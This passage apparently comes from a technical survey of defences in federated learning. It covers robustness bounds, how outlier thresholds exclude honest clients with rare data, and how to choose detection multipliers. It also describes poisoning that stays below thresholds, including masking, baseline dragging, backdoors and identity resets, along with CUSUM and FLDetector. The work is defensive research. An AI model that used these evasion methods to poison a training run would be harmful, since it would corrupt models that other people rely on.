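More data from the same clients can't always settle whether an unusual client is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a limit that holds for every training algorithm, whatever its threshold. Their bound uses two quantities:

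- δ is the share of clients that may be malicious.
- ζ² limits how much honest clients differ. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient.

For any algorithm, there is a set of clients for which the final model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\text{final model})\rVert^2 \ge C\,\delta\,\zeta^2,$$

where f is the honest clients' average loss and C is a positive constant. At the best model for the honest clients this gradient is zero, so the algorithm doesn't reach it. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

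A model with one parameter x shows why. Ninety clients prefer x = 0 and ten prefer x = 1, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value. If all 100 are honest, the best value of x is 0.1. If the ten are malicious, it is 0. The server receives the same information in both cases, so it returns the same answer, which must be at least 0.05 away from one of these best values.

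The same calculation works for any share δ and any distance a between the two preferred values. The best models are δa apart, so the error is at least δa/2 in one of the cases. For this loss the gradient equals the error, and ζ² is δ(1 − δ)a² when everyone is honest. The squared gradient is therefore at least

$$\frac{\delta^2a^2}{4} = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}.$$

If the server excludes the ten clients, its result is correct if they are malicious and off by 0.1 if they are honest. If it includes them at full weight, its result is off by 0.1 if they are malicious and correct if they are honest. Giving them half weight produces x = 0.053, which is off by about 0.05 in either case. Reducing the weight of doubtful clients therefore roughly halves the worst error here, but no response avoids error in both cases.

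The bound rules out a guarantee that a server will find the best model for its honest clients when some clients are malicious and the honest ones may differ in any way that ζ² allows. It doesn't mean that every attack succeeds or that the error is large. If the malicious share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound falls by a factor of ten. The bound applies only to algorithms that rely entirely on what the clients send. A server with trustworthy data of its own, including examples of the rare classes, can check whether an unusual update improves the model on those classes.

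Karimireddy and colleagues also show that the limit disappears if honest clients' disagreement shrinks as training proceeds. Their condition is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\lVert \nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \le B^2\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2,$$

where G is the set of honest clients and $f_i$ is client i's loss. At the best model the right-hand side is zero, so every honest client's gradient must be zero too. This can happen when a model is large enough to fit all the clients' data at once. Honest updates then converge, and an attacker that keeps disrupting training stands out more towards the end. To exploit this, the server's rule must tighten as honest clients come closer together, which is an argument for adaptive thresholds over fixed ones.

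The condition is demanding because the proof requires B² to be below 1/(60cδ), where c measures how accurately the server's rule estimates the honest average. With c = 1 and 10% of clients malicious, the limit is 1/6, so honest gradients may typically differ from their average by no more than about 41% of that average's length. Karimireddy and colleagues believe that models in realistic settings are typically large enough. But a larger model doesn't help when clients want different outputs for the same input. For example, if two groups of phone users continue the same phrase with different words, a single model can't fit both perfectly.

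### What the model loses when rare clients are excluded

Excluding unusual clients can prevent the model from learning what only they know. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 20 clients and no attackers, using handwritten digits. They made each digit less common than the one before and compared clients that had similar data with clients that had different data. The table gives the test accuracy of several rules for combining the updates:

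| Rule | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum (keeps the update closest to its neighbours) | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

None of these rules uses the kind of threshold described above, but the three that lose accuracy also favour the majority. Karimireddy and colleagues report that the resulting models learned only the two or three most common digits. Such models could reach 80% accuracy or more only if the test set also contained few of the rare digits. A model that recognises three of the ten digits would score about 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Overall accuracy can therefore stay the same even when a model fails on an entire group.

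A median can leave a large group of clients with no influence on the result. If 11 clients send +1 and ten send −1, the average is about 0.05 but the median is 1. Malicious clients can exploit this by copying one honest client exactly, which gives that client's data too much weight. In a test where clients held different data and five of the 25 were malicious, such copying reduced accuracy to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median of each parameter, while plain averaging kept 93%. Because the copies are identical to the original, no score of a single update can tell them apart.

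Centred clipping avoids the loss by keeping every client in the average. It starts from a guess of the average, measures how far each update is from that guess, and shortens any difference that exceeds a limit. A rare client still moves the model in its own direction. The limit in these tests came from a fixed formula, and Karimireddy and colleagues say that adapting it automatically is an open problem. Plain averaging did equally well without attackers, so the result shows only that clipping at this limit did no harm.

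The loss is greater when each client holds only one class. Panda and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices, each with images from a single class, with 100 taking part in each round and no attackers. Accuracy was 90.0% without a defence and 88.0% when the server clipped the updates' norms. With Bulyan, a rule that discards updates far from the others, accuracy depended on how many attackers the operator told it to expect. When told to expect two, Bulyan discarded ten of the 100 updates, and accuracy was 80.4%. When told to expect ten, it discarded 42, and accuracy was 23.5%.

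Some of that loss may come from how Bulyan combines the updates it keeps. Even so, the result is very different from that of the tests by Li, Cheng and colleagues, where a threshold at the mean made little difference to accuracy. How much a false alarm harms accuracy depends on whether the remaining clients can replace the excluded data.

A partial remedy, which Karimireddy and colleagues call bucketing, is to average client updates in small random groups before testing for outliers. Averaging two updates makes an unusual one less extreme and halves the squared distances between honest inputs. With groups of two, accuracy in the digit test rose to 93.3% for Krum, 95.6% for the median of each parameter and 97.3% for the geometric median.

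Bucketing also spreads malicious updates over a larger share of the inputs. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, about 19% of random pairs contain at least one of them. A flag on a pair doesn't identify which member caused it, so excluding the pair often excludes an ordinary honest client too.

### Base rates

Even when false alarms fall evenly on all honest clients, a small increase in their rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious and the server detects 90% of them, or 4.5 per round on average. The precision then depends on how many of the 95 honest clients it flags:

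| | False alarm rate 2.3% | False alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients flagged per round | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Honest clients flagged per round | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 67% | 32% |
| Precision if only one round in ten has an attack | 16% | 4% |

The normal curve predicts the 2.3% rate at k = 2, and the 10% rate is close to what the MAD threshold produces in the rare-data example. An operator who relies on the normal curve would expect a third of the flags to be wrong, but the actual share is two thirds.

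In the last row, all 100 clients are assumed to be honest in the other nine rounds. Those rounds add false alarms but no correct flags. Experiments that make 20% to 40% of clients malicious in every round therefore overstate the precision an operator can expect.

### Choosing the multiplier

Hallaji and colleagues tested *FedNIA*, whose threshold is also the mean plus k standard deviations, with k set to 1, 2 and 3. At k = 1 the server missed the fewest malicious models but rejected the most honest ones. At k = 2 it rejected considerably fewer honest models, and at k = 3 it missed substantially more malicious ones. They chose 2 as the best balance and used it as the default in their other experiments.

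That choice gives no explicit weight to either error. It also reflects a particular set of attacks and clients. Hallaji and colleagues say that extreme data imbalance may cause difficulty for *FedNIA*. If the threshold comes from the round's own scores, masking makes k = 2 miss at least one attacker in any group larger than 20% of the clients.

An operator who can estimate the costs of the two errors can calculate a multiplier. Let $C_F$ be the cost of flagging an honest client, $C_M$ the cost of missing a malicious one, and p the malicious share. Assume that honest and malicious scores are both normal with the same standard deviation, and that their means are D standard deviations apart. At the best threshold, a small increase saves as much in false alarms as it costs in missed attacks:

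$$(1-p)\,C_F\,\phi(k) = p\,C_M\,\phi(k-D),$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Taking logarithms gives

$$k = \frac{D}{2} + \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}.$$

For D = 4, the formula gives these multipliers:

| Cost of a missed attack compared with a false alarm | Best k if 5% are malicious | Best k if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 times as high | 2.2 | 2.6 |
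| 100 times as high | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The multiplier k should be lower when missed attacks do more harm relative to false alarms, and higher when attackers make up a smaller share of clients. A tenfold change in this relative harm moves k by only about 0.6, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between 2 and 3, but not between 2.2 and 2.4. The separation D matters more and is harder to estimate, because an attacker can choose it.

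These multipliers are the number of honest standard deviations above the honest mean. A server that uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole round needs a lower multiplier during an attack, because the attackers raise both. With 5% malicious clients, and false alarms and missed attackers weighted equally, the best threshold is 2.7 honest standard deviations but only 1.9 of the round's. In a round without attackers, k = 1.9 would flag 2.8% of honest clients, compared with 0.3% at the intended 2.7.

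If the operator can tolerate only a fixed number of false alarms over the whole run, the multiplier k must increase with the number of clients and rounds. If scores are normal and the honest mean and standard deviation are known, limiting ten clients over 100 rounds to one expected false flag requires k = 3.1. With 100 clients, k rises to 3.7 over 100 rounds and 4.3 over 1,000 rounds. These multipliers rely heavily on the upper tail of the normal curve, and masking makes them impractical for a threshold computed from the round's own scores.

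### Repeated flags

An operator can reduce false alarms from honest clients with random fluctuations by acting only on clients that the server flags repeatedly. At a false alarm rate of 2.3%, banning clients after a single flag would remove 90% of the honest clients that take part in 100 rounds. If a ban requires three flags in ten rounds, as in the test by Valadi, Englund and colleagues, an honest client has only about a 0.1% chance of being banned in a given stretch of ten rounds, provided the rounds are independent.

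Requiring repeated flags before permanently excluding a client doesn't protect clients with rare data, because their scores stay high from round to round. In the rare-data example, a threshold of mean + 2 standard deviations flags each of them in 90% of rounds, so practically all reach three flags within ten rounds. At k = 3, the rate falls to 22%, but each still has about a 38% chance of reaching three flags in that time. The rule can therefore permanently exclude unusual clients who would otherwise miss only the rounds in which they are flagged, even though it looks cautious for the average client.

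Some systems can't count flags, because in a very large population each device may take part in training only once, as Panda and colleagues assume.

Where clients do return, a record of flags can at least show how unevenly they are distributed. In the rare-data example, the ten clients receive practically all the flags, but would receive about 10% if flags were random. A record this uneven rules out ordinary noise, though it doesn't show whether those clients are malicious or unusual. An average false alarm rate would hide the unevenness. Dang and colleagues recommend that test results include overall performance, differences in outcome between clients, and the method used to divide the data.

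### Exclusion, reduced weight, a second check or rollback

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the server responds to a flag, so the operator should choose the response and the multiplier together.

Exclusion does a lot of harm when few clients share the excluded data. The ten rare clients would normally contribute 10% of an equally weighted average. A threshold of mean + 2 standard deviations keeps only about one of them in each round, which reduces their contribution to 1.1%. That would be the desired result if they were attackers. Exclusion is suitable when an attack could do serious damage in a single round, or when many other clients share the excluded data.

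Reducing a flagged client's weight is a compromise. If the server gives flagged clients half weight, the same ten clients contribute 5.8% instead of 1.1%, whether they are honest or malicious. False alarms do less harm, which allows a lower multiplier, but correctly flagged attackers keep more influence.

When the score is the norm of the update, clipping shrinks updates more the further they exceed the threshold. With the MAD threshold of 1.36, an update of norm 1.6 keeps 85% of its length, while one of norm 30 keeps less than 5%. The rare clients lose little, and an attacker can't dominate the average through size alone. However, clipping does little against attacks that use updates of ordinary size. Panda and colleagues tested clipping against colluding devices that made up 2% to 3% of the population. The attackers caused the errors they wanted 100% of the time on all four image datasets.

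Their own method adds a second restriction after clipping, without flagging anyone. The server combines the updates but changes only the parameters with the largest combined values, and carries the remaining values over to later rounds. This reduced the attack's success to between 2% and 23%. With no attackers, it also lowered accuracy for honest clients, by 10.2 points when the server changed 1,000 parameters per round and by 3.0 points when it changed 50,000. They used the stricter setting of 1,000 on three of the four datasets.

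A second check lets the operator use a low multiplier to select suspects without acting on every flag. In the base-rate example with a 10% false alarm rate, suppose the second check confirms 90% of the flagged attackers and 10% of the flagged honest clients. The server then acts on about four attackers and one honest client per round. This raises precision from 32% to 81% but lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81%.

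That improvement depends on the second check using different evidence. If it also penalises rare data and confirms 90% of the flagged honest clients, precision stays at 32%. Two tests based on distance from the majority can easily flag the same honest clients. CustodianFL's cosine check, which determines when its distance test runs, measures similarity to earlier models and so may be affected by the same unusual data. A test on held-out examples of the rare classes would provide more independent evidence, if the server can get them. A person can also investigate, but 14 flags per round would mean reviewing 1,400 cases over 100 rounds.

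Rollback discards everyone's work since the last saved model, so a false alarm harms ordinary clients as well as unusual ones. If the server discarded a round whenever it flagged any of 100 clients, k = 2 would waste about 90% of clean rounds under the normal curve. Limiting the waste to 1% would require k = 3.7 with 100 clients, or k = 3.1 with ten. In the rare-data example, k = 3.7 would set the threshold at 1.82. Each rare client would exceed it about 1.3% of the time, so the server would still discard about 12% of clean rounds.

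A server can avoid this multiplication of errors by basing rollback on one test of the combined model's held-out loss instead of on individual flags. Dang and colleagues include rollback and fallback policies among the safeguards for safety-critical deployments, where a damaged model may do far more harm than a lost round. The operator can also delay the decision by keeping the new model out of service while checking it. This reduces the harm from a missed attack, so the operator can use a higher multiplier.

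## Poisoning that stays below the threshold

A malicious update that scores below the threshold enters the average like any honest one. The threshold limits how far such an update can lie from the reference but not how often attackers can send one, so small shifts in the model can add up over many rounds.

### How far accepted updates can move the model

Suppose the server accepts only updates that lie within a distance R of the reference, and attackers hold a share p of the accepted weight. If $m_t$ is the average malicious update in round t, measured from the reference, the attackers contribute $p\,m_t$ to that round's average. No accepted update is longer than R, so their average isn't either. Over T rounds, their total contribution is therefore at most

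$$\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} p\,m_t \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p\,\lVert m_t\rVert \;\le\; pRT.$$

With p = 0.1, R = 1.6 and T = 50, the attackers can move the average by up to 0.16 in one round and 8 over the run, compared with returning the reference unchanged.

The attackers' steady push of 0.16 matters more than its size suggests because honest updates partly cancel one another. If each honest update has a length of 1.0 but their average has a length of only 0.2, the honest clients move the model by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per round, only slightly more than the attackers' 0.16.

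The total reaches pRT only if every push points the same way and honest clients never correct it. If honest updates instead undo 10% of the displacement each round, the displacement levels off at about 1.8 rather than 8, where the push of 0.16 equals the correction of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the displacement. Honest clients correct errors that appear in their own data, but a backdoor affects inputs they rarely or never see, so they may correct it much less.

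Greater variation among honest clients increases R, because the threshold has to be high enough to avoid flagging them. If honest distances have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean gives R = 1.6. If the standard deviation doubles, R rises to 2.2 and the limit over 50 rounds rises from 8 to 11. With the original standard deviation, lowering the multiplier k from 3 to 2 reduces R to 1.4 and the limit only slightly, from 8 to 7, and causes more false alarms.

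False alarms also loosen the limit by raising p, the attackers' share of the accepted weight. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server wrongly rejects 20 honest ones, p rises from 10% to 12.5%, and the limit at R = 1.6 rises from 8 to 10.

These figures assume that the server knows the honest mean and standard deviation. If it estimates them from the round's own scores, attackers can enlarge R through masking. At k = 2, ten attackers among 100 clients can raise the threshold from 1.4 to about 1.57. At k = 3 there is no limit, because ten equal scores can never exceed the threshold. A threshold of the median plus three scaled MADs stays at about 1.72 in a large round, which limits the displacement over 50 rounds to 8.6. Clipping every update to a fixed length R gives the same limit of pRT without excluding anyone.

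### A moving baseline can follow a gradual change

An adaptive threshold can miss a slow change because its reference moves with the change. In the earlier held-out loss example, the moving average started at 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a jump to 2.50 set off an alarm immediately. If the loss instead rises by 0.01 per round, it reaches 2.50 after 50 rounds without an alarm, ignoring noise. The moving average lags the newest loss by at most 0.1. This lag also inflates the variance, as it does when the loss falls, so at k = 3 the threshold eventually lies about 0.3 above the average.

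Experiments in 2019 showed that training error can keep falling until training converges even when attackers poison every round, so an alarm for unusual increases would not go off.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved limits on how far accepted data can drag a baseline. Their detector, designed for uses such as monitoring network traffic, flags any point more than a fixed radius from the average of past points. It adds every accepted point to that average. If all the new points are malicious, i of them can move an average based on n points by at most

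- ln(1 + i/n) radii if the detector keeps its whole history
- i/n radii if the average always has the weight of n points.

With n = 100, moving the baseline by three radii takes about 1,900 malicious points in the first case and 300 in the second. But a federated server can't rely on its whole history, since early rounds are a poor guide to what is normal later.

The second case matches the usual moving average. At β = 0.9 the newest value has a weight of 10%, so n is 10 and the baseline can move by one radius in ten rounds. This applies to detectors that keep a separate average for each client, such as *STAR-FL*, because a malicious client supplies every value in its own average.

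A baseline that all clients share is much harder to move, because honest data pull it back. If a share ν of the points is malicious and the baseline has moved by D radii, the malicious points push it outwards in proportion to ν and the honest points pull it back in proportion to (1 − ν)D. The two balance at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

which is 0.11 radii when 10% of the points are malicious and 1 radius when half are. Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. Their proof assumes that honest points stay centred on the original baseline and that the detector accepts all of them. In federated training the honest updates themselves change as the model moves, so the pull towards the original baseline may be weaker.

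A baseline that has moved far enough will also start to reject honest points, which removes some of the pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a detector that restores a safe baseline and stops updating when its false alarm rate exceeds a cap α. The limit becomes

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For ν = 10%, this is 0.12 radii with a cap of 1% and 0.23 radii with a cap of 10%. A federated server can't identify which of its flags are false, but it can track the total number of flags and freeze the baseline when that number rises unexpectedly.

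Freezing the baseline early in training prevents attackers from dragging it. *GShield* (2025) describes a defence that assumes the first several rounds are free of attackers. The server collects similarity scores during those rounds, and their mean and variance define normal behaviour for the rest of training. Attackers who appear later can't change that baseline, but the defence depends on the early rounds being clean, and the baseline can become outdated like any fixed cut-off.

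### Adding up evidence over rounds

A bias that is too small to notice in one round becomes clearer when the server averages a client's scores over many rounds. The random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, while a constant bias stays the same. A bias of half a standard deviation in one round equals two standard deviations of the average after 16 rounds and three after 36.

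*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses the same effect to combine updates. Each client contributes a moving average of its own updates, known as momentum. This reduces the variation among honest clients and exposes small deviations that attackers coordinate over time. The paper proves that any training procedure without such a history will diverge under some attacks of this kind, and that training converges when it combines momentum with a robust rule for averaging clients.

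A client's history helps only if the client keeps the same identity. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites work showing that poisoning kept consistent over many rounds evades recent defences, and concludes that detectors need memory. It also notes that malicious clients can disconnect and return. If a returning client gets a clean record, the server loses the evidence it had gathered, so an operator needs identities that are hard to replace.

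### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become large enough to act on. If $z_t$ is a client's score in standard deviations above normal, the server computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - a)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit H. The allowance a is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. It makes the sum of an ordinary client drift back to zero, and the zero floor stops a client from building up credit through a long period of good behaviour.

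The table compares a CUSUM with a single-round test at k = 3. The scores are assumed to be independent and normal, with a known mean and standard deviation. Setting a = 0.25 and H = 8.01 gives the CUSUM the same false alarm rate as the single-round test.

| Lasting rise in a client's score | Average rounds to an alarm, single-round test | Average rounds to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 741 | 741 |
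| 0.5 standard deviations | 161 | 29 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 11 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 | 3.5 |

Like the moving-average charts described earlier, the CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones.

Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, built a CUSUM for federated clients that doesn't need normally distributed scores. During 50 rounds without attacks, the server finds the few directions that contain most of the variation in client updates. In each later round, it scores each client by the length of the part of its update outside those directions. It ranks the clients by score, converts the ranks to values with a standard normal distribution, and updates a cumulative sum for each client.

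If all clients' data come from the same distribution, every ranking of the clients is equally likely, whatever the distribution of their scores. The server can therefore choose the limit H by simulating random rankings before training starts, so an attacker can't raise it with an extreme score.

Xie and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with five clients, one of which turned malicious after round 50. The server took 4.1 to 5.1 rounds on average to detect it across three kinds of attack, which is close to the fastest possible. A client that always ranks first among five has an average value of 1.4, so with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 3.28, it takes about four rounds to reach the limit. (The paper's formula subtracts half this allowance, but its limits fit the stated false alarm rate only if the full allowance is subtracted.) A CUSUM of update norms took about eight rounds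 to detect corrupted data and 21 to 22 to detect noise added to the model's parameters.

They set the limits to give one false alarm every 30 rounds on average, which kept the experiments short. At that rate, a clean run of 100 rounds would have about three false alarms, and a detection delay of 21 rounds is only slightly shorter than the average wait for a false alarm. A higher H would make false alarms rarer but delay detection.

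Xie and colleagues call the assumption that clients are similar a major limitation. An honest client with rare data could rank first in every round, and the server would flag it after about four rounds, as quickly as an attacker. Comparing each client with its own past would account for stable differences between clients, but an attacker could shift that baseline more easily.

### FLDetector

Instead of asking whether a client differs from the others, a server can ask whether its updates are consistent with one another. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, reasoned that an honest client's update should change predictably as the model changes. They predict client i's update in round t as

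$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update and $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the global model. The matrix $\hat H^t$ estimates how updates change when the model moves, and the server calculates it from the last ten rounds. Detection then works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates.
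2. Divide each distance by the sum over all clients, so that rounds are comparable.
3. Average each client's result over the last ten rounds to get its suspicion score.
4. Use the gap statistic, which compares the scores with evenly spread random ones, to decide whether they form more than one cluster.
5. If they do, split the clients into two groups and flag the group with the higher average score.
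6. Remove the flagged clients and restart training.

The clustering replaces a multiplier, and the server flags nobody if it finds only one group. However, the server repeats the test every round until it flags someone, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues report false alarm rates only for runs with attackers.

They made 28% of the clients malicious and tested four attacks on three image datasets, starting detection at round 50. On FEMNIST the server found every malicious client with all four rules for combining updates, and it flagged between 0% and 20% of the honest ones. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with two of those rules:

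| Attack | Plain average: honest clients flagged | Plain average: malicious clients missed | Median of each parameter: honest clients flagged | Median of each parameter: malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering overall accuracy | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 11% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor divided among clients | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor with updates limited to evade robust rules | 14% | 36% | 15% | 7% |

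The last attack most closely resembles poisoning that stays below a threshold, and it gave the worst results. Even so, when the server combined updates using the median, it removed enough attackers to reduce the backdoor's success rate from 95.2% to 1.8%. Missed attackers do more damage under plain averaging. On handwritten digits, the server missed 11% of the malicious clients in two of the backdoor attacks, and they kept the backdoors working more than 99% of the time.

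Zhang and colleagues also tried the same procedure with update norms as scores. In the CIFAR-10 test of the attack on overall accuracy, with the median rule, this version flagged every honest client and no malicious ones. Scores based on consistency over time detected attackers that update norms would have ranked as the least suspicious.

When malicious clients attacked in only half of the rounds, in blocks of 50, their scores rose quickly during an attack and fell back to the level of honest clients afterwards. The server detected them around round 60, about ten rounds after the first attack began. In a test of one attack on one dataset, detection was less accurate against attackers that tried to match the predictions, but the backdoor rarely worked because their updates also did less damage.

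Detection also became less accurate once the share of attackers or the differences between clients' data passed a level that varied by attack. A client that trains normally on mislabelled data may be hard to detect, because its updates should follow the prediction about as closely as an honest client's. The theoretical guarantee covers only attackers that reverse their updates, and only when clients have similar data.

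### How many observations a client's record needs

All clients in the *FLDetector* experiments took part in every round. If a client takes part in only one in ten rounds, its previous update is ten rounds old on average, and the prediction has to account for a much larger change in the model.

Behfar and Mortier calculate the cost of missed rounds in the second part of their theorem on intermittent participation. A detector that tests one client's updates for a constant bias b, with noise of standard deviation σ, needs at least

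$$K \ge \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

observations of that client. Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power (the chance of detecting a real bias), and each z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. For 5% significance and 80% power, the two quantiles are 1.96 and 0.84. A bias of half a standard deviation then requires 7.85/0.25, or about 32 observations.

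| Bias, in standard deviations | Observations needed | Rounds needed if the client joins one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 126 | 1,260 |

Many of the experiments described earlier lasted 100 rounds or fewer. Over 320 rounds, attackers who hold 10% of the weight and bias each update by half a standard deviation of one client's noise could move the average by 0.1 × 0.5 × 320 = 16 standard deviations, if honest clients didn't correct the movement.

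The calculation is optimistic for the server because it assumes the direction of the bias is known in advance. The 5% significance level is also lenient, since it would flag about 50 of 1,000 honest clients. Tightening it to 0.27%, the two-sided equivalent of three standard deviations, raises the number of observations needed to detect a bias of half a standard deviation to 59, which takes 590 rounds.

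Behfar and Mortier take this as a reason to compare replicas instead of keeping client histories, although their own method was worst at detecting slow drift. The server can also pool records from clients in the same organisation. This collects observations faster if those clients share a bias, but the server then can't identify which of them is responsible.

The server can instead use the history of the global model, which has no gaps when clients miss rounds. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes SafeFL, in which the server generates synthetic data from a series of past global models and uses that data to detect malicious clients. Detection became more accurate as the series grew longer, and it remained effective on CIFAR-10 when the server selected only a fraction of the clients each round. But if poisoning had already shifted the past models, it could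 also distort the synthetic data.
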